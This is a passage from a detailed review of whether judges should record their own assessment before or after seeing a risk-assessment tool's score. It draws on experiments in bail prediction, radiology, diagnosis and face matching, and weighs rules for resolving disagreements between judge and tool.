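Agudo and colleagues defend using lay people by citing earlier work in which professionals behaved much like lay people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues preferred lay people because judges differ in their habits, local norms and experience with such tools. That is a reasonable concern when comparing judges from different courts, but researchers could address it by randomly assigning judges within a court to one order or the other. A court would also want to know about these habits.

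In the Pennsylvania experiment, online participants made half of their assessments in ten seconds or less. Of the 1,438 people who started, about 900 failed a check on whether they were reading the profiles. A busy bail judge may be quick too, but she can ask a question when the file is unclear. The experiments also left out the lawyers' arguments and the defendant's presence. If judges benefit from assessing a case first because they notice things the tool can't detect, experiments with profiles made up mainly of the tool's own inputs will understate that benefit.

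Predicting rearrest is also a different task from choosing a sentence. Fogliato and colleagues compared their participants' predictions with the sentences judges had given in Pennsylvania. Among people convicted of drug offences, judges had imprisoned 68% of those with felony charges and 21% of those with misdemeanours, although nearly the same shares were later rearrested (47% and 45%). When the offence was one level more serious on the state's scale, the odds of prison were 63% higher, but the odds that participants would predict a rearrest were only 5% higher.

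The participants were also not accountable to anyone. In a third study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people became more responsive to the program's advice when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for correct predictions or for avoiding one particular kind of mistake. Judges are not paid to agree with a tool, but fear of blame could have a similar effect. None of these experiments included serving judges.

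## Experiments on order in medicine and face matching

Medical researchers have tested professionals on tasks close to their daily work, using cases for which a biopsy or a panel of experts had already supplied an answer, which courts seldom have. Other researchers have tested lay people on simpler tasks, such as matching faces. In this section, too, "judge-first" refers to a group that answered before seeing the AI's output and "score-first" to a group that saw it from the start, although none of the participants were judges.

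Specialists can follow a machine's mistakes when they see its answer first. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Of 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Over all 40 mammograms, that works out to about 62% correct for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced group, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

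The gap in performance between right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm from wrong ones, because it includes the help from right ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates the harm better, because its nine readers saw the same brain scans with and without an AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers called it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Experience seems to protect people from some false alarms, but the mammogram results suggest that this protection is unreliable.

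### Radiologists who had already decided

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. (Riccardo Fogliato also led the Pennsylvania experiment.) Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding, and a red triangle flagged those at 60% or above. Eight radiologists answered before seeing the AI's output and could then revise their answers, while the other eleven saw the output from the start. The study counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it.

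| | Judge-first | Score-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 89% | 91% |
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 65% | 71% |
| Marked a finding just below the flag line (AI confidence 55–59%) | 25% | 20% |
| Marked a finding just above the line (60–65%) | 40% | 48% |
| Right, all findings | 90% | 91% |
| Right when the AI was right, clearer findings only | 94% | 96% |
| Right when the AI was wrong, clearer findings only | 66% | 62% |

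The two rows around the flag line are the best evidence of anchoring. The AI's confidence hardly differs between findings just below the line and those just above it, yet the score-first group marked the ones above it 28 percentage points more often. In the judge-first group the difference was 15 points, so the flag influenced people more when they saw it before deciding.

That influence was weaker for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the two groups marked it about equally often (65% and 67%), but for less serious findings the figures were 65% and 76%. Fogliato and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing their results, so it needs another test. If it holds, judges may anchor less on a tool's prediction when deciding whether to jail someone than when choosing a minor condition of release.

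The judge-first group largely ignored the AI, changing only 70 of its 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. The group probably should have changed more. The AI agreed with the panel on 94% of findings, compared with 90% for the group, which implies that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of their remaining disagreements. However, the panel's verdict is an imperfect standard, because its members often disagreed with each other.

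Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people avoid the effort of reopening an analysis they have just finished. The radiologists had 33 answers to revisit for each X-ray, whereas a judge with one estimate and one score would have less to do. The judge-first group also found the AI useful for fewer images (17% against 36%), although that difference could be due to chance. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image, so recording an answer first took no extra time.

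Seeing the AI's score first had one unexpected advantage. When radiologists marked an urgent finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the score first wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had judged first. Radiologists who had already committed to a judgment seem to have taken the disagreement less seriously.

### Deciding first to make people think

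A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive decision. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request.

The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

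| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost when they saw a wrong suggestion immediately. Over all meals, the steps made almost no difference, because people also used correct suggestions slightly less. Judging from the figures, people using the forcing steps found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals on which the AI was right, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion immediately.

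Buçinca and colleagues combined the results of the three steps and found no significant differences between them, so the 27% covers all three, not just deciding first. If the figure was about the same for people who decided first, many of them must have recorded the right answer and then abandoned it, because about half would have found the right ingredient unaided but only about a quarter had it in their final answer.

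The forcing steps were also less popular. People tended to give lower ratings to the designs with which they performed best when the AI was wrong, and they found the system more complex with a forcing step. Judges' opinions of the double check may therefore be a poor guide to whether it works.

### AI as a first or second opinion in diagnosis

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, doctors in a trial of diagnosis readily used a second opinion. For *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues recruited 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. The doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, and graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored their reasoning, final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

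The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, doctors saw its analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first using ordinary references, then gave their answers to the AI and received its analysis. The AI also summarized where it and the doctor agreed or differed, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

Doctors who answered first scored 75% on average before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%. The three-point difference in final scores could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, and this difference was statistically significant.

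Even if one order worked better for these doctors, it might not be better for judges. The AI alone averaged 87%, so anyone who moved towards its answers would usually improve. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's answers, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. With a less accurate tool, a judge would correct fewer mistakes and have more chances to make new ones.

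The way the AI presented its analysis may have mattered more than the order. Sánchez reports that in an earlier trial, doctors with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The newer trial used the same cases and scoring, and its doctors gained far more. They were also more used to such tools, so the AI's summary may not explain all of the gain.

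When doctors answered first, their answers influenced the AI too, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. Everett and colleagues found that, in a sample of cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the cases where it had received them beforehand, and in 3% of matched cases where it had not. A court that used a language model would therefore have to seal the model's assessment before the judge made one, as with a tool that depends on staff ratings.

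### Advice only after a contradiction

Courts could also show judges the tool's output only when it contradicts their provisional assessment. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this approach with 86 people recruited online. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs without help, 40 while seeing an AI's prediction, and 40 with conditional advice, where they answered first, saw the prediction only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. The AI was right for 92.5% of pairs.

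The next table converts the results for conditional advice into counts per 1,000 pairs.

| | AI right (925 pairs) | AI wrong (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer agreed with the AI, so no advice appeared | 827 | 19 |
| AI contradicted the first answer, person kept it | 40 | 47 |
| AI contradicted the first answer, person switched | 58 | 9 |

People who had the right answer and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 84% of the time (47 of 56 pairs). People who had the wrong answer and then saw right advice kept theirs 41% of the time (40 of 98). Unlike the participants in the Broward County experiment, they could often tell right advice from wrong when it contradicted them. They made 58 helpful switches and 9 harmful ones, which raised the number of right answers from 883 to 932.

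People who saw the prediction from the start got about 923 of every 1,000 pairs right. The difference was not statistically significant, though both groups did better than people without advice. Conditional advice reduced errors when the AI was right, from about 56 to 40 per 1,000 pairs, but increased errors when it was wrong, from about 21 to 28.

The 19 shared errors explain why. When a person and the AI made the same mistake, no advice appeared and nothing prompted a second look. Seeing wrong predictions from the start added only about two errors per 1,000 pairs, compared with people's unaided first answers. The judge-first order therefore had very little anchoring to prevent, and it led to nine harmful switches. However, Kokje and colleagues kept the AI's real error rate, so they had few wrong predictions to study.

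People switched in 44% of contradictions, compared with about 5% for the veterinary radiologists and 23% in Broward County. They had good reason to listen to the face-matching AI because it was very accurate. If it had been right only 68% of the time, like the Broward County program, and people had responded to right and wrong contradictions in the same way, there would have been about 43 helpful switches and 38 harmful ones per 1,000 pairs, eliminating almost all of the gain.

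Letting people choose whether to see the AI's prediction did not improve accuracy either. In another of the face-matching experiments, 80 people could request the prediction for half the pairs, and did so about a quarter of the time. They tended to follow the predictions they requested, probably because they were unsure. When the prediction was wrong, they did better without it.

Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, avoided revision altogether by using eye photographs that three specialists had already labelled without seeing the AI's output. If the AI and one specialist agreed, their answer stood. If they disagreed, another specialist's independent label decided the case. In this simulation, the AI roughly halved the number of human readings, and accuracy for two of the three diseases was similar to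 that of human readers alone.

Shared errors remained a problem for the third disease, age-related macular degeneration. The AI alone missed 67 positive photographs, and the procedure recovered between 2 and 20 of them, depending on which specialists took part. The study also did not measure how the deciding specialist would behave after seeing the first two answers. Two of its authors work for the AI's maker, and the same three specialists helped set the right answers.

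### Checking a machine's first reading

RisCanvi's validators start from a machine's rating and decide whether to change it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists checked first readings, made by either an AI or another radiologist, of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could accept or dismiss the marks from the first reading or add their own, and they knew whether the marks came from an AI or a radiologist in only half the cases.

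| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reading right | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Final decision right | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Cancers found in the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Women recalled for more tests, per 1,000 screened | 208 | 168 |

The recall figures are estimates for ordinary screening, where few women have cancer. Starting with the AI would bring in 40 more women per 1,000 for tests while finding a smaller share of cancers.

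These results don't show that the radiologists deferred to the AI. The AI's first readings were much less accurate, mainly because it raised more false alarms, but the second readers made up more than half of the difference. When Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew who had made the first reading (19.1% against 13.6%). The second readers had learned about the AI's weaknesses beforehand, and a court could give judges the same kind of information about its tool.

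Their scepticism also did harm. In 13 readings, they dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked. These made up about half of the cancers missed when the AI read first. They did not dismiss any cancer that a radiologist had marked. A validator who has seen many false alarms could likewise dismiss a correct warning.

The study compared two kinds of first reader, so it did not test whether the radiologists would have done better by reading the mammograms before seeing the AI's marks. The results also depend on the threshold the researchers set for the AI to mark an area as suspicious. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but probably more missed cancers.

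### How much carries over to courts

Radiologists and judges learn about their mistakes differently. A woman recalled by a radiologist has more tests, which usually reveal a false alarm, and a missed cancer may show itself later. Because of the selective label problem, a judge who follows a tool's recommendation to detain never sees evidence that it was wrong, so over the years the tool's warnings may look more reliable to her than they are. The experiments cannot show this effect because the face-matching and breast-screening participants did not learn whether their answers were right, and a few sessions would be too short for it to develop anyway.

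What a result means also depends on how common the outcome is, as with RisCanvi's success rate. Only about 7% of the possible findings in the dog X-rays were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have been right more often than either group. A court testing the double check on a rare outcome would learn more by counting missed warnings and false alarms separately.

The breast-screening researchers included far more cancers than a radiologist would normally see, and they acknowledge that this may have made the second readers more vigilant. A bail judge who sees the same routine charges all morning may check a score less carefully than those readers checked the AI.

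Even with perfect information about risk, judges would still have to decide how much risk justifies detention. Radiologists face a similar choice when they decide how many healthy women to recall to find one more cancer, but a recall usually means another test, while a detained defendant can lose his job before any court has convicted him. Two judges can agree that a defendant's risk is 20% and reasonably disagree about releasing him. If researchers scored one of those judges as wrong, they would be judging her by their own values. Medical results therefore apply better to a judge's estimate of risk than to her decision on bail.

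For sentencing, there may be no right answer to compare the judge's decision with. A biopsy can show that a shadow on a mammogram is cancer, but no later event can show that a burglar should have received 18 months instead of 24. If he reoffends, the sentence may have been too short, or prison may have made him more likely to offend. The judge also had to consider what sentence he deserved.

Researchers could still test whether the judge-first order changes sentences, and whether it leads different judges to give more similar sentences in the same case. Greater similarity would be hard to interpret, though, because judges who see the same score first might become more consistent even when the score is wrong. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists agreed more when they saw the AI first (0.55 against 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because they were looking at the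 same flags.

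## When the judge and the score disagree

A judge who has written "20%, release" and then sees a recommendation of cash bail needs to know what she may do next. The rule for disagreements might leave her free to change her mind, require her to give reasons, let her move in only one direction, or send the case to someone else. Any such rule can improve decisions only in cases where she and the tool differ.

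### What a court could gain in 1,000 cases

Suppose a court decides 1,000 bail cases, and we know whether each person would come to court if released. The judge's provisional assessment is right in 650 cases, the tool is right in 680, and both are wrong in 200, so at least one is right in 800. Adding 650 and 680 gives 1,330, which counts the cases where both are right twice. Both are therefore right in 1,330 − 800 = 530 cases.

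| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 530 | 120 |
| Judge wrong | 150 | 200 |

The judge and the tool disagree in 270 cases, of which the tool gets 150 right and the judge 120. If the judge always switches to the tool's answer, she corrects 150 mistakes and makes 120 new ones, a gain of 30 right decisions. If she switched only in the 150 cases where the tool is right, she would reach 800 right decisions, so she has much more to gain from choosing well when to switch than from following the tool more often.

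Lay people have differed greatly in this skill. In the Broward County experiment, participants switched in about 23% of disagreements and chose no better than chance. In the face-matching experiment, they switched 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. Here is what the same habits would do in the 1,000 cases:

| How the judge responds to a disagreement | Helpful switches | Harmful switches | Right final decisions |
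|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 650 |
| Always switches | 150 | 120 | 680 |
| Switches like the Broward County participants | 35 | 28 | 657 |
| Switches like the face-matching participants | 89 | 19 | 720 |

Both groups were free to revise, so the same rule could add 7 right decisions or 70. The gain is probably closer to 7 when judges predict behaviour, because a bail file may contain nothing that shows which prediction is right, whereas people matching faces could look at the photographs again.

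### Mistakes that the judge and the tool share

The judge and the tool agree in 730 of the 1,000 cases, but in 200 of those (27%) they are both wrong. The rule doesn't apply to these 200 cases because there is no disagreement, and the judge may become more confident in the wrong answer.

In the next table, the accuracy of the judge and the tool stays the same and only the number of mistakes they share changes. If their errors were independent, they would share about 112 mistakes (35% of 32% of the cases).

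| Shared mistakes | Disagreements | Tool right, judge wrong | Judge right, tool wrong | Agreements that are wrong | Most right decisions possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 446 | 238 | 208 | 20% | 888 |
| 200 | 270 | 150 | 120 | 27% | 800 |
| 300 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 32% | 700 |

Always switching to the tool's answer gains 30 correct decisions in every row, because the tool is right in 30 more cases than the judge. But as their mistakes overlap more, they disagree less often, and the judge has fewer chances to do better than the tool. A court with only 70 disagreements in 1,000 cases might think all was well, although nearly a third of the agreements would be wrong.

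To find mistakes that the judge and the score share, a court also has to review some of the cases where they agree. If a second judge reread a random 73 of those 730 files, about 20 would contain a shared mistake. She would probably miss some of these because she would be reading the same incomplete files.

### Free revision and written reasons

Letting the judge freely revise her assessment after seeing the score costs nothing and leaves her responsible for the decision. She may still stick too closely to her first estimate, trust the tool when she shouldn't, or be swayed by fear of blame. Requiring her to write reasons might help, but a lot depends on whether keeping her estimate or changing it creates the extra work.

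China appears to have the kind of rule that Brookings recommends. The Decoder, citing the *South China Morning Post*, writes that judges who reject an AI system's advice must issue a written statement. This makes it easier to follow the tool than to reject its advice. In the 1,000 cases, the rule would push the judge towards always switching to the tool's answer when they disagree. That gains 30 correct decisions with this tool, but would lose 30 with a tool that was right in 620 cases.

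A court could instead require the judge to give reasons when she abandons her provisional assessment. This would make her less likely to give up a sound assessment because of the tool, but also less likely to correct a mistaken one. If the requirement halved both the helpful and the harmful switches of a judge who behaves like the Broward County participants, her gain from the tool would fall from 7 decisions to about 4. If writing reasons made her more selective, cutting harmful switches by half but helpful ones by only a fifth, her gain would rise to 14.

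Requiring the judge to give reasons after every disagreement, whether she keeps her own answer or adopts the tool's, avoids favouring either one. She would have to write 270 explanations per 1,000 cases, and the court would have to reject stock phrases such as Kentucky's "flight risk". A useful reason names a fact that someone else can check, such as the overlooked court date or the sister's spare room. The experiments on order did not test a duty to give reasons, so its effect on judges is unknown.

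### Changes towards leniency only

Another rule would let the score make a decision more lenient but never harsher. The judge who wrote "20%, release" could not set cash bail because of the tool's 40%, but a judge who wrote "detain" could release someone because of a low score. The argument for this rule is mainly moral. If jailing a harmless person is worse than releasing someone who misses court, a court may want to use an unreliable tool only to keep people out of jail.

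According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pennsylvania courts began consulting the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020 to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences. But this lenient purpose does not prevent a judge from treating a high score as a reason for a longer sentence, whereas a one-way rule that allowed scores to be used only for leniency would.

Whether judges should follow the tool only when it favours release depends on which disagreements it tends to get right. Suppose that in 170 of the 270 disagreements the judge wants to detain and the tool favours release, and that the tool is right in 110 of them. In the other 100, the tool favours detention and is right in 40. Following the tool only when it favours release corrects 110 decisions and spoils 60, which leaves 700 right decisions in total, compared with 680 if the judge follows it in both directions.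 If the tool were instead usually right when it favoured detention, the one-way rule could make decisions worse. A court would need its own records to know which was true of its cases.

Judges could also get round the rule. If a judge knows she can't become stricter later, she may write "detain" in doubtful cases to keep that option available, and her provisional assessment would no longer record her actual view. The rule would also prevent her from correcting an oversight, such as the second missed date. An exception could let her rely on the missed date itself, which she can verify in the file, but not on the score.

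### Showing the score only when it is likely to help

In the face-matching experiment, participants saw the AI's prediction only when it contradicted their own. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a second model to predict whether showing the score would help. They began with data from Green and Chen's bail experiment. In the group that predicted first and saw the score afterwards, 36% of first predictions were closer to the outcome than the tool's, and 32% of those, or about one in nine of all first predictions, got worse after the participant saw the score.

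One model uses the defendant's profile, the score and the person's first prediction to estimate whether the tool is closer to the truth than the person is. If so, the person sees the score and may revise the prediction. Otherwise the first prediction stands. The model was trained on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment.

Noti and Chen tested it with 1,096 people recruited online, who each predicted how likely each of 50 defendants was to break the terms of their release. Everyone who could see a score made their own prediction first. The "ideal policy" in the table used the actual outcomes to decide when to show the score, so no court could use it. Accuracy is again 1 minus the squared error, and predictions above 30% count as high risk.

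| | Never shown | Always shown | Shown at random | Learned policy | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.781 | 0.825 |
| Adopted the score exactly when it differed | – | 31% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Kept the terms but rated high risk | 53% | 38% | 39% | 23% | 20% |
| Broke the terms but rated low risk | 36% | 42% | 44% | 51% | 38% |

The learned policy did significantly better than always showing the score, but the gain was small. With the policy, people did only as well as a constant answer of "30%", and the tool alone averaged 0.80.

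Much of the improvement also came from rating fewer people as high risk. About a third of the defendants broke their terms. At that rate, compared with always showing the score, the learned policy would wrongly rate roughly 102 fewer of every 1,000 defendants as high risk and 31 more as low risk. A court that considered a wrong release three times as bad as a wrong detention would hardly benefit, because the 31 additional errors would count as 93.

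Among participants who were shown the score at random, those who happened to see it less often gave it more weight. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice. A judge might likewise pay attention to a rare warning that she would ignore if every file came with one, but she would then also be more likely to follow a warning that was wrong.

In a courtroom, a learned policy for showing or hiding scores would control what evidence the judge sees. It might hide a favourable score because it predicted that her own estimate would be more accurate, and the defence might never learn of the score. Releasing every score to both sides after the decision would partly solve this problem. Judges would also learn to read a hidden score as approval of their estimate, but the learned policy chose correctly between showing and hiding only 74% of the time.

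### A second judge or a panel

Agudo and colleagues proposed that an external auditor or a committee should settle disagreements, but they did not test this. The 1,000 cases illustrate what it would require. If a second judge reads the 270 disputed files and gets 60% of them right, that adds 162 right decisions to the 530 that the first judge and the tool both got right, for a total of 692.

The judge has to be right in more than 56% of the disputes to do better than always following the tool. That may be harder than it sounds, because disputed cases are often difficult, and a judge who is right 65% of the time overall could do much worse on them. With 300 shared mistakes and only 70 disputes, even being right in 60% of the disputes would not be enough, because she would add 22 right decisions, while always following the tool would add 30.

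The second judge should record her own answer before she learns which answer came from the first judge and which from the tool. Otherwise she may defer to one of them, and the court will have the same problem with a second judge. If the choice is between release and detention, her independent answer gives one side a majority, much like the third reading in the simulation with eye photographs.

Agudo and colleagues note that when an official changes RisCanvi's rating, a different person has to validate the change. An official who confirms a wrong rating does not need this validation. A balanced rule would send every disagreement to the second judge, including those in which the first judge now wants to adopt the score.

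Rereading 270 files out of 1,000 is a lot of work for a bail court, and a defendant could spend the extra day in jail. A less demanding rule would have the court gather more information before the same judge decides. *Ghosting the Machine* quotes auditors of the Pennsylvania tool who expected counties to order presentence reports more consistently if they followed its high-risk and low-risk flags. A court could similarly order a report when the judge and the tool disagree. Preparing the reports would still take staff time, and Pennsylvania's probation officers had already objected to the tool as an unnecessary burden.

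### Warnings about unusual sentences

At sentencing, software can compare the judge's draft sentence with those in similar cases and flag it if it differs greatly from them. The software needs a draft to check, so the judge has to assess the case first.

Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Pennsylvania and the Idaho Justice Project built models that a court could adapt to double-check a judge's own assessment. They used about 57,000 federal sentences from 2016 and 2017, Government Technology reported. The first model estimates the usual sentence from legally relevant facts, such as the offence and any mandatory minimum. The researchers called a sentence especially long if it exceeded 90% of those in cases with the same relevant facts, and 6% of sentences did. A second model adds details that should not matter, including the judge's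 and the defendant's race and gender, and predicts before sentencing who is likely to receive an especially long sentence.

The second model's AUC is 0.64, near the bottom of the range for bail tools. Aaron Horowitz, one of its creators, doubts that courts will or should use it. The team built it partly to argue that anyone who finds it too inaccurate to protect defendants should also object to similar existing tools that count against them.

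Chinese courts already use warnings of this kind. Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes a platform at the Jiangsu High People's Court that reads the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates a "deviance ratio" between the predicted sentence and the actual one. The platform issues a warning when the ratio passes a fixed threshold. If the ratio were the difference divided by the prediction, a 36-month sentence where the platform predicted 24 months would give a ratio of 0.5.

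A ratio like that measures how far a sentence is from what courts usually impose. If courts have punished small drug sales too harshly for years, a judge who passes a fair sentence will get the warning, while one who misreads the file but happens to choose the usual sentence won't. The American warning at least applies only to long sentences, so it can't push a judge to be harsher.

It also matters who receives the warning. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) encourage deviation warnings. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's summary lists them under judicial management, alongside inspecting irregularities and preventing corruption, rather than under help with deciding cases. The *Opinions* also state that AI must never replace the judge and that the judge remains accountable. Jamestown Foundation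 describes a court platform in the city of Yibin that flags preselected types of case and warns higher courts. A judge who knows that her superiors will see a warning has a reason to avoid it whether or not her sentence is right.

Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, report other scholars' concern that recommendation software discourages judges from dissenting. They add that tighter control may be a goal of the reforms rather than a side effect. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) describes judges who start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it. If that is common, the draft is no longer independent, because the judge has written it to avoid the alert. The predictions behind the alerts may also be unreliable. Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021), in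 *Automating Fairness?*, found that the courts' data were incomplete and their algorithms often untested. In March 2026 the president of China's Supreme People's Court warned that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

### What a log can measure

A court that records each provisional assessment, score and final decision can measure how its judges respond to disagreements. The simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the judge adopts the tool's answer. The court should calculate separate rates for disagreements where the score favours release and those where it favours detention. A judge whose rates are 10% for release and 60% for detention may have an unremarkable overall rate, even though she is using the tool mainly to detain people.

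Once the outcomes are known, the court can calculate two more rates:

helpful switch rate = helpful switches ÷ cases in which the judge was wrong and the tool right

harmful switch rate = harmful switches ÷ cases in which the judge was right and the tool wrong

Suppose a judge switches to the tool's answer in 30 of the 150 disputed cases where the tool is right and in 24 of the 120 where it is wrong. She gains six right decisions overall, but she switches 20% of the time in both groups, so she can't tell good advice from bad. She gains only because the tool is right in more of the disputed cases than she is. If she switched much more often when the tool was right than when it was wrong, the court would have a reason to let her revise freely.

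A judge can also use the log to check whether her provisional assessments drift towards the tool's scores over time. Noti and Chen found signs of such drift within 50 cases. Their tool never gave anyone a risk of 0%. People who never saw its scores chose 0% in 10.5% of their predictions, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who saw the score in every case, after making their own prediction, almost stopped choosing 0%. Under the learned policy, which showed the score in about a third of cases, people kept choosing 0% (in 11.0% of predictions). A judge who records her assessment first may therefore still be influenced by a tool she consults every day. Comparing her provisional assessments with those of judges who have never used the tool would help to show how far hers had drifted.

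### Missing outcomes for detained defendants

Because of the selective label problem, a court can check only some of the decisions a judge changes on the tool's advice. A judge who wrote "detain" and then released a man will learn whether the change was helpful, but a judge who wrote "release" and then detained him won't, because no one can observe what the man would have done if released.

Suppose a log records 60 cases in which the judge changed her decision after seeing the score. In 40 of them she switched to release, and 28 of those defendants came to court and 12 did not, a net gain of 16 right decisions. In the other 20 she switched to detention. If all 20 would have come to court, the 60 changes led to a net loss of 4 right decisions. If none would have, they led to a net gain of 36. A court that counted only the known outcomes would report a gain of 16 and might be wrong about whether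 the tool helped at all. Its count would also include the 12 mistaken releases but no mistaken detentions, however many there were.

The court can't assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. The judge may have released one man because his sister offered him a room and detained another because nobody came. Mikaela Meyer, who worked on the model of long sentences, told Government Technology that bail tools have the same weakness, since their developers see outcomes only for people whom courts released. She added that the usual definition of failing to appear includes both people who flee and people who have no transport or can't get time off work.

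Comparing judges can recover some of the missing information. If a court assigns cases at random and one judge releases 80% of defendants while another releases 60%, the first judge releases some people whom the second would have detained, and researchers can observe how they behave. Neither judge's cases reveal much about the 20% whom both would detain.

### Randomising the order

A court cannot tell from a log whether the judge-first order works better than the score-first order, because the log has no score-first cases for comparison. The court could use case numbers, as the Dane County trial did, to assign the order. The judge would record her assessment first in even-numbered cases and see the score first in odd-numbered ones. She would see the score before deciding in every case.

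Despite the missing outcomes, random assignment would let the court compare needless detentions when judges see the score first and when they make their own assessment first, as Ben-Michael and colleagues compared needless cash bail. But the court would need roughly 4,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct decisions from 65% to 68%, even if it knew every outcome.

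The harder problem is that each judge hears many cases and remembers them. After writing down an estimate in every even-numbered case, she may start to form one silently in the odd-numbered cases before looking at the score. The two groups of cases would then become more alike, and the court might conclude that the order makes no difference. What she learns from the scores can also affect her later provisional assessments.

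*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* analyzes how such carry-over can distort a trial that shows judges the score in some cases and hides it in others. In one of its models, a judge follows the tool more readily the more often she sees it. Suppose the share of disagreements in which she follows the tool rises steadily from 20%, when she has not been seeing scores, to 60%, when she sees one in every case. In a trial that shows her the score in half of her cases, she would follow it in 40% of disagreements. If always following the tool would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points, this trial would find an effect of 4 points, but showing her the score in every case would raise the rate by 6.

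Carry-over can also exaggerate the tool's effect. A judge who grows tired of high-risk warnings will take them more seriously when a trial shows her half as many, so the tool would look more influential in the trial than it would be in daily use. If she sees the tool make mistakes, she may trust it less in later cases.

The Dane County researchers found no significant sign of carry-over. Their test compared different orderings of the cases but kept the share with a visible score the same, so it could miss an effect that depended on that share. In simulations that applied the paper's first model to the Dane County data, changing how often judges saw the score altered the estimated effect for non-white women by up to ten times but hardly changed it for white men. Because the simulated judges behaved as the model assumed, the result indicates how misleading a trial could be but doesn't measure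 how misleading the real one was.

A court can prevent carry-over between the two orders by assigning each judge to one of them for the whole trial. This requires many judges, because if they differ as much as Virginia's did, one unusually strict judge could determine the result of a trial with six. A court with fewer judges could have each one work in both orders, in blocks of several weeks, with the starting order chosen at random. Excluding the first week of each block from the results would give old habits some time to fade.

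## Rules and proposals on when a tool may enter a criminal case

The best-known American ruling on risk scores and the European Union's AI Act both restrict how courts may use such tools, but neither specifies when in a case the judge sees the output. Courts therefore have some freedom to test having the judge assess a case before seeing the score, although the defendant's right to a fair hearing limits how they can arrange this.

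### Proposals that show the judge a prediction before she decides

Bennett proposes that federal judges write down a sentencing range before looking at the Guidelines, and Agudo and colleagues recommend that people judge a case before seeing an AI's assessment. Two legal writers who want machine learning to help with sentencing would bring it in earlier.

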